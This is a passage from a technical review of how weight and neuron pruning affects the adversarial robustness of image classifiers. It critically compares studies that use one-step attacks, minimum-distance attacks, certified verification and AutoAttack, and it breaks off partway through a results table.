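Guo and colleagues pruned the layers of the LeNets equally. In the CIFAR-10 networks, they left the first and last layers dense so that accuracy would not fall too early.

In all four cases, both metrics rose with pruning up to some level of sparsity and then fell. The rise in r₂ is the main difference from the linear classifiers. Guo and colleagues report the same pattern under other attacks, including the penalty method and a randomised version of the one-step attack.

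Using ten separately trained parents is a strength of this design, since a quirk of one training run can't explain the pattern. The baseline is a weakness, because the pruned models were trained further after every round and the original dense models they are compared with were not. Some of the rise might therefore come from retraining. Guo and colleagues trained the LeNet references for 50,000 steps, by which point the training loss had stopped falling. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because the distances can keep changing after the loss levels off.

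A related experiment on MNIST used an L1 penalty on the weights during training, without pruning, to make activations sparser, meaning that more of the hidden units are off for a given image. The table gives the results for three levels of activation sparsity. The first row for each network gives the accuracy of the reference models.

| Network | Units off before the last layer | r₂ | r∞ | Accuracy |
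|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.25% | 1.3213 | 0.2862 | 98.20% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.92% | 1.5903 | 0.3993 | 98.27% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.22% | 1.1440 | 0.2098 | 97.96% |
| LeNet-5 | 51.26% | 2.7831 | 0.7388 | 99.11% |
| LeNet-5 | 97.54% | 3.1688 | 0.7729 | 99.19% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.64% | 2.0799 | 0.6741 | 99.10% |

At the middle level of sparsity, r₂ rose by 20% for LeNet-300-100 and by 14% for LeNet-5. These increases are much larger than the variation between models. For LeNet-5, the reported variation was 0.15 before pruning and 0.12 after. If those figures are standard deviations over ten models, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, and r₂ rose by 0.39. At the highest sparsity, LeNet-5's r₂ was 25% below the reference, although its accuracy differed by only 0.01 percentage points.

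### Over-pruning

Similarly, in the pruned networks, r₂ could fall sharply before accuracy on ordinary images did. Guo and colleagues call this over-pruning and examined it in two sparse networks from an earlier paper by Guo and other co-authors. The pruning method in that paper, dynamic network surgery, can restore removed weights that turn out to matter. It had shrunk LeNet-300-100 by a factor of 56 and LeNet-5 by a factor of 108.

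| Network | Sparsity | r₂ | r∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 1.3899 | 0.2663 |
| LeNet-300-100, sparse | 98.21% | 1.1058 | 0.3823 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 2.7226 | 0.7887 |
| LeNet-5, sparse | 99.07% | 1.7383 | 0.6791 |

LeNet-5 became less robust by both metrics, with r₂ falling by 36% and r∞ by 11 percentage points. For LeNet-300-100, r₂ fell by 20%, but r∞ rose by nearly 12 percentage points. A researcher who measured only r∞ would conclude that removing 98% of this network's weights had made it more robust.

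Each row describes only one network, so we can infer little from these results about how often such changes occur. But the changes are large compared with the differences between training runs. The ten LeNet-300-100 references in the main experiment varied by about 0.02 in r₂ and 0.01 in r∞.

The disagreement could be genuine, because removing weights can shorten L2 distances and lengthen L-infinity distances in the same network, as in the toy example. Pruning a deep network would have the same effect if it concentrated the gradient of the logit gap on fewer pixels. The disagreement could also come from the choice of budget, since the sparse network might be ahead on the L-infinity curve at ε = 0.1 but behind at other values. A reviewer asked for results at other values of ε, but the main text of the published paper gives only this one.

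### Could the attacks have produced the pattern?

The rise in r∞ could also come from the attack. A single step along the gradient's signs misses adversarial examples wherever the network is far from linear, and it may miss more in one network than in another. This is a serious problem at a budget of 0.1, because Bosman and colleagues later measured verified mean L-infinity distances of only 0.042 and 0.073 for two ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks. If LeNet-300-100 is similar, most of its images have an adversarial example within 0.1, and its true robust accuracy at that budget may be far below the 27% that the one-step attack found. The 38% for the sparse version may be just as inflated, or more so.

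On CIFAR-10, the same budget is about three times the 8/255 that researchers commonly use. A strong attack of that size would probably reduce an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to almost zero. Any accuracy that remains under the one-step attack, and any change in it after pruning, would then mostly reflect the attack's failure to find adversarial examples.

The r₂ values are more informative because DeepFool takes several steps, although its distances can still be much larger than the minimum. On the ResNets, DeepFool also failed to fool the network on some images. Guo and colleagues say only that the second and later steps make little sense for these images and can be disregarded. If they recorded the length of the first step, that isn't the size of a perturbation that fooled the network, and it could be larger or smaller than the minimum distance. The ResNet results for r₂ are therefore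 the least reliable of the four.

As a further check, Guo and colleagues computed CLEVER scores, but these only estimate a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that gradient masking inflates the score, just as it inflates the distances found by attacks. If pruning made gradients less informative, DeepFool and CLEVER could both report larger distances even if robustness hadn't improved.

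Proofs avoid this problem, and later work provides some evidence from them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found that pruning generally improved certified robustness in ReLU networks. They attribute this to more stable units. When fewer units can switch on or off within the perturbation budget, the verifier computes tighter bounds and has fewer cases to split. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier proofs rather than from a change in the decision boundary.

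The warning about over-pruning has better support than the claim that moderate sparsity helps, because the large falls in r₂ are harder to attribute to attack error than the moderate rises. DeepFool's successful perturbations for the sparse LeNet-5 average 1.7383, so that network's true mean distance can't be larger. For the dense LeNet-5 to be no more robust, DeepFool would have to overestimate the dense network's mean distance by at least 57%. For LeNet-300-100, it would have to do so by at least 26%. An overestimate of 14% to 20% on the sparser networks alone would account for the rises in the activation experiment, and DeepFool could plausibly make errors of that size.

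The LeNets are small enough to test this again with better tools. Several strong minimum-norm attacks on all ten references and their pruned copies would show whether r₂ still rises. A verifier could help resolve the disagreement over LeNet-300-100, since the network has only 400 hidden units and its sparse version keeps fewer than 5,000 weights. Verified L-infinity distances for the two versions would show whether the sparse one is better at resisting small changes or only at resisting a one-step attack.

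## Why other studies of ordinarily trained networks disagree

Guo and colleagues concluded that moderate pruning makes ordinarily trained networks more robust. In the same year, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, found that their pruned networks kept the original accuracy but became more vulnerable to attack. Three later studies of networks trained without adversarial examples gave mixed results. These last four studies report accuracy under attack, usually at a single budget, rather than distances.

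Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) review the early evidence in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. They report that Wang and colleagues removed small weights, or filters made up of small weights, from a small MNIST network and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10. The pruned networks did worse than the dense ones under the one-step fast gradient sign method, and neither kind withstood PGD. Wang and colleagues suspected that pruning had reduced the networks' capacity. Pavlitska and colleagues give no figures for these networks and consider the evidence weaker than that from studies favouring pruning.

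The three later studies had different aims. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues pruned small networks to make them easier to verify. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Jordao and Pedrini proposed pruning as a defence. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021), Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle compared nine pruning methods under three norms.

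| Study | Networks | What they removed | Attack | Effect on accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Small convolutional network, wide residual network | Weights or filters | One-step, PGD and one other | Lower; near zero for all under PGD |
| Guidotti and colleagues | Two fully connected networks | 50–90% of weights or 25–80% of neurons | One-step | Depends on data and kind of pruning |
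| Jordao and Pedrini | ResNet56, MobileNetV2, VGG16 | Some filters, layers or both | One-step | Higher for two networks, lower for one |
| Merkle and colleagues | Four convolutional networks | 50–98% of weights, kernels or filters | One for each of L0, L2 and L-infinity | Small gains, then large losses |

### One-step attacks and large budgets

Guidotti and colleagues report a "robustness" figure computed with Foolbox, a software library of attacks, but they don't define it. They used the one-step attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, so the figure is most likely the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. Their dense MNIST networks have values of 32% and 36%, which are also fairly close to the 27–29% that Guo and colleagues found for a similar network with the same attack and budget. If this reading is right, the figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, not a distance.

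| Removed | MNIST, small network | MNIST, large network | Fashion-MNIST, small network | Fashion-MNIST, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.2% | 36.0% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 50% of weights | 35.7% | 41.8% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 70% of weights | 34.6% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 90% of weights | 34.6% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 25% of neurons | 26.4% | 36.7% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 50% of neurons | 20.4% | 30.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
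| 75–80% of neurons | 17.0% | 15.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% |

On MNIST, removing weights raised the figure in every case, and removing neurons lowered it in five cases out of six. The results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, are only weak evidence that the effect of pruning depends on the data set. The pattern appears to reverse there, but every value is below 8%, because even a one-step attack of this size fools the networks on nearly all the images. Three of the five increases after neuron pruning are also no larger than 0.2 points, and Guidotti and colleagues mention no repeated runs. Attacks with smaller budgets, or measurements of minimum distance, would test this better.

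Jordao and Pedrini used the one-step attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. ResNet56 classified 21.6% of the attacked images correctly before pruning and 25.3% after they removed a tenth of its filters and fine-tuned it. Four other rules for choosing the filters gave gains of 3.0 to 4.3 points, and removing layers instead gave a gain of 3.2 points. Filter pruning raised MobileNetV2's accuracy on attacked images by only 0.6 points and lowered VGG16's by 2.2.

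A stronger attack at this budget would probably reduce the accuracy of all these networks to nearly zero. In Merkle and colleagues' tests, PGD at an eighth of the budget reduced a dense ResNet18's accuracy to 35%, although on larger images. Jordao and Pedrini's gains may therefore come mostly from images on which a single-step attack fails but a multi-step attack would succeed.

They also tested each network on adversarial images made for the other. The pruned ResNet56 correctly classified 32.7% of the images made for the dense network and 25.3% of those made for itself. The dense network correctly classified 33.9% of the images made for the pruned network and 21.6% of those made for itself. Since both networks did better on each other's images than on their own, the pruned network's higher accuracy on the dense network's images is not evidence that pruning made it more robust.

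Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither Guo and colleagues nor Jordao and Pedrini tested their networks with PGD. But weak attacks can't fully explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues used the same one-step method as Guo and colleagues and found lower robustness rather than higher.

### Sparsity, budget and norm

Merkle and colleagues' study shows that the result can depend on how much of the network is pruned. They repeatedly removed half the remaining weights, kernels or filters and retrained the network after each round. A kernel is the part of a filter that reads one input channel. They chose what to remove either by magnitude, within each layer or across the whole network, or at random. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

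Merkle and colleagues used the Brendel–Bethge attack for L0, Carlini and Wagner's penalty method for L2, and PGD with 40 steps for L-infinity. The first two are minimum-norm attacks, so they produced a distance for each image on which they succeeded. But Merkle and colleagues published only the accuracy at four budgets for each norm. The table gives the accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets for a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, pruned by removing the smallest weights across the whole network.

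| Test | Dense | 50% sparse | 75% sparse | 87.5% sparse | 93.75% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| L0, 20 pixels | 68.1% | 70.6% | 69.3% | 66.6% | 62.1% |
| L0, 170 pixels | 27.7% | 31.0% | 26.4% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| L2, 10 | 61.9% | 60.9% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 51.5% |
| L2, 25 | 21.6% | 24.3% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
| L-infinity, 0.125/255 | 74.6% | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
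| L-infinity, 1/255 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 15.8% |

At 93.75% sparsity, the network was slightly more accurate than the dense one on ordinary images but less accurate at every attack budget, by 2 to 23 points. Guo and colleagues also found that pruning too much reduces robustness. Pavlitska and colleagues reviewed other studies and report that robustness falls before accuracy once compression passes a critical level.

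The gains at 50% sparsity are less certain. Merkle and colleagues tested this network on only 256 images, so a gain of 3.4 points amounts to about nine images. With that many images, a single accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Comparing the same images and averaging over five seeds would narrow the margin, but they don't report the spread.

The effect of 87.5% sparsity depends on the perturbation budget. Under L-infinity, it made no difference to accuracy under attack at 0.125/255 but lowered it by 9 points at 1/255. About as many images as before pruning were further than 0.125/255 from the decision boundary, but fewer were further than 1/255. Two studies could therefore disagree about whether pruning reduces robustness if one tested only the smaller budget and the other only the larger.

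Under L2, Merkle and colleagues found that some pruned networks did better than the dense one even at high sparsity, especially after filter pruning. This may be because their L2 attack, a penalty method, missed many perturbations within the budget. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 length of only about 1.5, so every perturbation that PGD found at 1/255 is well within an L2 budget of 10. PGD left the dense network with 34.8% accuracy, so the network's true robust accuracy at the L2 budget can't be higher, yet the penalty method gave 61.9%.

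Either the penalty method missed adversarial examples for at least 27% of the images, or the L2 budgets are in a different unit. A different image size wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because an L2 length of 10 would require more than six million values per image. Merkle and colleagues chose each set of budgets so that the smallest barely affected the dense network and the largest fooled it on more than half the images. A weak attack method would therefore have led them to choose larger budgets. They also assumed, without testing, that gradient masking isn't a problem for pruned networks. The L2 results, which favour pruning most, are thus the least reliable part of the study.

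### Removing weights or whole neurons

On MNIST, Guidotti and colleagues' figures rose when they removed weights and mostly fell when they removed neurons. But the training also differed, because before removing neurons they trained with a penalty that pushes the scale of each neuron's output towards zero, so that unimportant neurons stand out.

At its strongest setting, this penalty alone reduced the small network's figure from 32.2% to 20.0% and the large network's from 36.0% to 15.1%. Removing 75–80% of the neurons and fine-tuning then lowered the small network's figure to 17.0% and left the large network's unchanged. At the middle setting, both networks were at 35.3% with the penalty alone, and removing half the neurons lowered the small network to 20.4% and the large one to 30.9%. The drop can therefore come from either the penalty or the removal.

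Barsbey and colleagues suggest a reason why both could matter. If a few neurons hold most of a layer's weight, the layer strongly amplifies changes in a few directions, and an adversary can aim the perturbation along them. Such a layer is also easy to compress, because removing the other neurons changes little. They call this property compressibility, and it can arise during training, before any pruning.

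A toy layer with four inputs and four neurons shows why the kind of sparsity matters. All three versions below have the same Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

| Weights | Nonzero weights | Frobenius norm | Largest change in a neuron per unit of L-infinity perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| One weight of 1 in each neuron | 4 | 2 | 1 |
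| Four weights of 1 in one neuron, the rest zero | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The last column is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron. Both sparse layers have lost 75% of their weights, but one is half as sensitive as the dense layer and the other twice as sensitive.

Barsbey and colleagues' bound includes both effects. For a layer W with h inputs and h neurons,

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,\epsilon_r}{k_\nu}\,\|W\|_F .$$

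The left side is the sensitivity in the table's last column, and $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. $k_\nu$ is the number of dominant neurons, and $\epsilon_\nu$ is the other neurons' share of the total absolute weight. The spread $\beta_\nu$ is the fraction by which the smallest dominant neuron is smaller than the largest. Within each neuron, $k_r$ is the number of dominant weights, and $\epsilon_r$ is the Euclidean norm of the remaining weights divided by that of all the neuron's weights.

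When the ε and β terms are zero, the bounds for the three toy layers are 2, 1 and 8. The first two are exact, and the third is twice the true value. Having fewer dominant neurons raises the bound, while having fewer dominant weights within each neuron lowers it. The second effect matches the linear classifiers of Guo and colleagues, in which sparse weights had a small L1 norm relative to their Euclidean length.

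For L2 perturbations, the singular values of W take the place of the neurons. These are the factors by which the layer stretches its main directions, and the largest, $\sigma_1$, is the most it can stretch any perturbation. If k values dominate, each is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$, so their sum is at least $k(1-\beta)\sigma_1$. Their sum is also a share $1-\epsilon$ of the sum of all the singular values, which is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F$. Together these give

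$$\sigma_1 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

The bound can be very loose for highly compressible layers. When k is smaller than √h, the bound can exceed $\|W\|_F$, although $\sigma_1$ never does. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also derive lower bounds on the sensitivity and report that these have similar implications.

To cover a whole network, they multiply the bounds for its layers and correct for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. For two classes and a standard loss, they prove that an attack of size δ can raise the average loss by at most $\delta\,\hat L\,\|C\|$, where $\hat L$ is the network's combined bound and $\|C\|$ is the size of the output weights. Because this is an upper limit, a network with a high value could be vulnerable but isn't necessarily. Still, in a small network whose layers they restricted to different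 ranks, the limit and the measured increase in loss had a correlation of 0.947.

This result leads to the opposite conclusion from Guo and colleagues' theorem because the two analyses hold different things fixed. Guo and colleagues delete some weights and leave the others unchanged, so the overall size of the layer's weights shrinks. Barsbey and colleagues keep that overall size fixed and change how it is distributed among the weights. In practice, pruning reduces the overall size and fine-tuning can restore some of it, so neither analysis alone predicts the outcome.

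### Tests of the concentration argument

Barsbey and colleagues first trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units and a penalty that concentrated its singular values. They rescaled the weights at every step to keep their Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also lined up more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden layer's output more, as the argument implies.

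Concentrating the weight in a few neurons or restricting the layers to low rank also lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for both a fully connected network and a ResNet18. Results were similar with two other convolutional networks and two other data sets. The tests on ordinarily trained networks used APGD at budgets of 2/255 under L-infinity and 0.125 under L2, which are stronger tests than a one-step attack at a very large budget. The share of ordinary accuracy that survived the attack also fell, so lower accuracy on unaltered images doesn't explain the decline.

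Barsbey and colleagues also looked for universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many images. The network became more vulnerable to them as its weight became more concentrated. Increasing only the overall size of the weights made it more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. This supports the idea that concentration creates a few weak directions that many images share.

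In the same paper, Barsbey and colleagues tested transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Compressibility reduced accuracy under attack in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. It also reduced it in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after fine-tuning on captioned photographs with a penalty that favours a few neurons. They tested CLIP on ImageNet without training it for those classes. These experiments also use fixed perturbation budgets, not minimum distances, and they don't include language models.

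Most of the networks in these tests were easy to prune but had not been pruned. When Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet18s, the network trained for compressibility kept its accuracy and robustness better than the ordinary one as pruning increased. But it did not match the ordinary network's unpruned results at any level of pruning. These results are good evidence against training networks to rely on a few neurons, but much weaker evidence about removing small weights from an ordinary network, because that doesn't necessarily concentrate the remaining weight in a few neurons.

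### Differences in training

Pavlitska and colleagues emphasise retraining, noting that both studies in favour of pruning retrained their networks and that retraining made pruned networks more robust in most experiments they reviewed. But retraining doesn't guarantee a gain, since many networks became less robust in two studies outside the review, by Guidotti and colleagues and by Merkle and colleagues, which also retrained after pruning.

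Retraining can also make pruning look better than it is. Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned their pruned CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the training data and compared them with dense networks that had no matching extra training. However, they also trained the pruned ResNet56 from random weights, and its accuracy under the one-step attack was 1.6 or 3.6 points above the dense network's, depending on the length of training. The smaller architecture may therefore help on its own, but changing the training length alone shifted the result by 2 points. Bai and colleagues' comparison raises the same concern, because the apparent effect of pruning changed sign between learning-rate schedules.

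In another experiment, Jordao and Pedrini removed one filter at a time from a trained network without fine-tuning the remaining weights. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under the one-step attack and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one point. But they counted any gain, however small, so the experiment may only show that a one-step attack is sensitive to slight changes in a network.

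Barsbey and colleagues report that fine-tuning after pruning can add to a network's vulnerability, with robustness falling much faster than ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning can therefore either raise or lower a pruned network's robustness.

### When pruning makes a proof easier

Certified results avoid the problem of weak attacks but introduce another. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Wang and their co-authors report large gains after pruning. Their abstract refers to standard training, but the networks in their main experiments were trained either adversarially or with certified training, which uses provable bounds. They ran a verifier on 200 images per data set, for at most 300 seconds per image. Their table compares adversarially trained dense networks with copies that kept only 3% of their weights after magnitude pruning.

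| Data set and L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack: dense | Pruned | Verified accuracy: dense | Pruned | Seconds per image: dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 81.2% | 75.3% | 1.5% | 39.0% | 298 | 86 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 2/255 | 89.2% | 84.4% | 2.0% | 31.0% | 294 | 188 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.6% | 55.4% | 1.5% | 23.5% | 279 | 135 |

Verified accuracy rose on every data set, while accuracy under attack fell. For the dense networks, the average verification time was close to the limit, so the verifier evidently ran out of time on most images. An image doesn't count towards verified accuracy if its proof is unfinished, even if it has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

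Apart from sampling error, true robust accuracy lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, this range is 1.5% to 68.6% for the dense network and 23.5% to 55.4% for the pruned one. Because the ranges overlap, pruning may have increased or decreased robust accuracy. The results show only that the verifier could prove robustness on more inputs for the pruned network.

A proven bound can even rise while the minimum distance falls. In a variant of the earlier example with two cancelling ReLU terms, the logit gap is 1 + 2ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x) and the input is x = 0. No perturbation changes the answer, but a method that tracks each unit separately can prove robustness only to perturbations smaller than 0.5. If pruning removes the first unit and fine-tuning halves the weight of the second, the gap becomes 1 − ReLU(x). The proven bound then doubles to 1, while the minimum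 distance falls from infinity to 1.

Li and Wang say the proofs are easier partly because of the more stable units mentioned earlier and partly because having fewer weights narrows the range of values at each layer.

The networks with certified training give better evidence for pruning. On CIFAR-10, removing 87% of the weights raised ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0% and verified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1%. Verification time barely changed, so faster proofs can't explain much of this gain, though tighter bounds might. Robust accuracy lies between verified and ordinary accuracy, and these ranges still overlap for the dense and pruned networks. Li and Wang also verified the network after each of 16 rounds of pruning and reported the best result, which slightly favours pruning.

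Guidotti and colleagues' verification results show the same problem in ordinarily trained networks. They ran three verifiers on the small MNIST network, limiting each search to ten minutes. One verifier, MIPVerify, searches for the nearest adversarial example and so could have supplied minimum distances, but Guidotti and colleagues report only how many searches finished.

None of the three verifiers finished a search on the dense network. With 75% of the neurons removed, they finished 20 of 20, 16 of 20 and 18 of 19 searches. With 90% of the weights removed instead, they finished 14, 5 and 8. Yet under the one-step attack, the network with fewer neurons had 17.0% accuracy and the one with fewer weights had 34.6%. The network with fewer neurons was easier to verify, despite looking less robust, because the verifiers need variables and constraints for every ReLU unit. Removing a neuron eliminates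 its variables and constraints, while removing weights leaves most of them in place.

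## Pruning networks trained to resist adversarial examples

At the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, a strong attack leaves an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with almost no accuracy, so pruning can hardly make its robust accuracy worse. An adversarially trained network typically keeps 40% to 50% accuracy. Engineers who prune such a network want its smallest adversarial perturbations to stay as large as they were, and the main question is how much robustness the network loses. If an attack misses more adversarial examples in sparser networks, the loss looks smaller than it is.

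### What sparsity costs a robust network

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, measured how accuracy and robustness change with sparsity in a small convolutional network of 460,000 weights. At each sparsity, they trained one network from scratch on ordinary images and another on adversarial examples. At 75% sparsity, the network trained on ordinary images kept 92% of its dense counterpart's accuracy. The adversarially trained network kept 74% of its dense counterpart's accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, and 79% at 2/255. Larger networks lost robustness more slowly, but still faster than they lost accuracy.

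They didn't prune a robust parent in this experiment, and the two percentages come from networks that were trained differently. Their main results allow a comparison within one network. The table gives the accuracy of their pruned CIFAR-10 networks on ordinary images and under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Network | Sparsity | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of dense ordinary accuracy | Share of dense accuracy under PGD |
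|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0% | 82.7% | 51.9% | – | – |
| VGG-16 | 90% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 97% | 95% |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 89% | 80% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 0% | 85.6% | 57.2% | – | – |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 83.7% | 55.2% | 98% | 97% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 75.6% | 47.3% | 88% | 83% |

Whether robustness falls faster than ordinary accuracy depends partly on how the loss is measured. Accuracy under attack falls faster here too as a share of its starting value, but in percentage points the two fall by about the same amount. At 99% sparsity, VGG-16 loses 9.5 points of ordinary accuracy and 10.2 points of accuracy under PGD.

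The usual explanation for the extra harm is that pruning reduces capacity, and adversarially trained networks need more of it. Their decision boundary has to stay outside a whole ball around each training image, so it must be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

### Choosing weights with robustness in the objective

Magnitude pruning takes no account of how a weight affects robustness. The alternative is to look for the set of weights that gives the lowest loss on adversarial examples:

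$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N,\ \|m\|_0\le k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(w\odot m,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i).$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed, $k$ is the number of weights to keep, and $w\odot m$ is the pruned network. The inner maximum is the attack. A network with millions of weights has too many possible masks to try them all, and a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient.

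HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, gets around this by giving every weight a score that can take any value:

1. Train the dense network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Start each score in proportion to its weight, scaled separately in each layer.
3. Compute the adversarial loss using only the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, and update all the scores as if the selection step had a gradient.
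4. After 20 passes through the data, remove the weights with the smallest scores and fine-tune the rest on adversarial examples.

Suppose two of four weights, 0.9, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, can be kept. Ignoring a common factor, HYDRA's scores start at about 1, −0.56, 0.44 and 0.11, so it initially selects 0.9 and −0.5, as magnitude pruning would. If the updates change the second score to −0.5 and the third to 0.6, HYDRA keeps 0.9 and 0.4 instead.

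HYDRA's accuracy depends heavily on the scores it starts from. At 90% sparsity, VGG-16 kept 49.5% accuracy under PGD with HYDRA and 47.7% with magnitude pruning, but only about 45% when HYDRA's scores started at random. At 99% sparsity, it kept 41.7% with HYDRA, 34.1% with magnitude pruning and about 36.5% with random starting scores. Learning the scores therefore helps most when few weights remain.

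In 2019, Ye and co-authors proposed a different method, based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Piras, Pintor and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey, *Adversarial Pruning*, that ADMM splits the problem into two simpler ones and alternates between them. In its standard form, ADMM keeps a second, sparse copy of the weights. One step trains the real weights on adversarial examples, with a penalty for differing from the copy. The other updates the copy by keeping the largest real weights and setting the rest to zero. A running correction strengthens the pull toward the copy over time.

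With the same four weights, the first copy is (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0), so the penalty pulls the last two weights towards zero. If the third weight is important for robustness, the adversarial loss pushes it away from zero, and it may become larger in magnitude than the second and replace it in the next copy. The method still removes the smallest weights at the end, but only after training has adjusted them. HYDRA keeps the weights fixed until fine-tuning and changes only the scores.

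The third method, Adversarially Trained Model Compression (ATMC), comes from Gui and co-authors (2019). It combines adversarial training with several kinds of compression in one optimisation problem. Besides pruning, these include factorisation, which replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Sehwag and colleagues describe it as another use of ADMM.

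Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with ADMM by pruning the same adversarially trained VGG-16, which had 44.2% accuracy under PGD. At 90% sparsity, accuracy under PGD was 45.1% with HYDRA and 44.4% with ADMM. At 99% sparsity, it was 37.9% with HYDRA and 34.1% with ADMM. Both methods slightly exceeded the dense network's accuracy at 90% sparsity, but only the pruned networks had further adversarial training.

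In one of their experiments, they took an ordinarily trained VGG-16 with 0% accuracy under PGD and searched for the half of its weights that gave the lowest adversarial loss. Keeping only those weights, unchanged, raised accuracy under PGD to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for the adversarially trained dense network. Searching for a mask is therefore a kind of adversarial training, because it uses adversarial examples to decide which of millions of weights to keep. When a network pruned this way does as well as its parent, the search may have made up for damage caused by removing weights.

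### The distortion figure of 2020

Most studies of adversarial pruning report only accuracy at a fixed budget. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) also reports a "distortion lower bound" for each network. This figure, which looks like a distance, is the smallest budget at which PGD finds an adversarial image on a given batch, averaged "across all samples". The experiments removed 30%, 60% or 90% of the weights, filters or channels from adversarially trained networks, then retrained them on adversarial examples.

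Like any measured distance, the figure is an upper bound on the minimum distance, not a lower bound as its name suggests, because PGD may have missed a closer adversarial example.

The definition is also ambiguous about what the average covers. If the search stops when any image in the batch fails, the result is the smallest measured distance in the batch, which can rank networks differently from the average distance. In the first five-image example, the batch minimum is 0.4 for the dense network and 0.1 for the pruned one, although the pruned network has the larger average. A batch minimum also shrinks as the batch grows, and it is zero if any misclassified image is included.

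Neither reading fits the numbers well. The dense ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has a distortion of 2.519, with no unit given. If the unit is 1/255, this is too small for an average over images. PGD failed at a budget of 8/255 on 49.4% of the test images, and these alone would contribute at least 0.494 × 8 = 3.95 to an average measured with the same attack. With the same unit, 2.519 also seems too large for a batch minimum. The network classifies another 33% of the images correctly until PGD changes them by 8/255 or less. If their distances are spread evenly, about one test image in ten is within 2.5/255 of the decision boundary, and a large batch would almost certainly include several much closer.

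The distortion figures are also erratic. All eight pruned versions of a DenseNet had lower accuracy under PGD than the original, yet seven had a larger distortion. At 90% sparsity within each layer, accuracy under PGD fell from 44.3% to 36.7% while the distortion rose from 1.109 to 2.000. With this definition, noise is the more likely explanation, although a network can lose robust accuracy at one perturbation budget while its average distortion increases.

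The accuracies are more useful. Removing 90% of ResNet18's weights, chosen by ranking them across the whole network, lowered accuracy under PGD from 49.4% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 14.4% to 17.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. These are good results for such a sparse network, but it isn't clear that sparsity caused the gain on Tiny-ImageNet. The pruned networks had extra training, and the results are from the point in training where the sum of ordinary and adversarial accuracy was highest.

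### Twelve pruned networks under AutoAttack

PGD can overestimate robust accuracy, so in 2023 Piras and colleagues attacked 12 networks pruned with ATMC, ADMM and HYDRA again, this time with AutoAttack, in the paper whose analysis of individual images appeared earlier. They compared the results with figures from the original papers or, where these gave none, from the original code. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the drops calculated from the two columns before them. (Two of the drops printed in the paper don't match its own columns.)

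| Method and network | Sparsity | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 90% | 43.78% | 38.20% | 5.58 |
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 95% | 43.24% | 36.30% | 6.94 |
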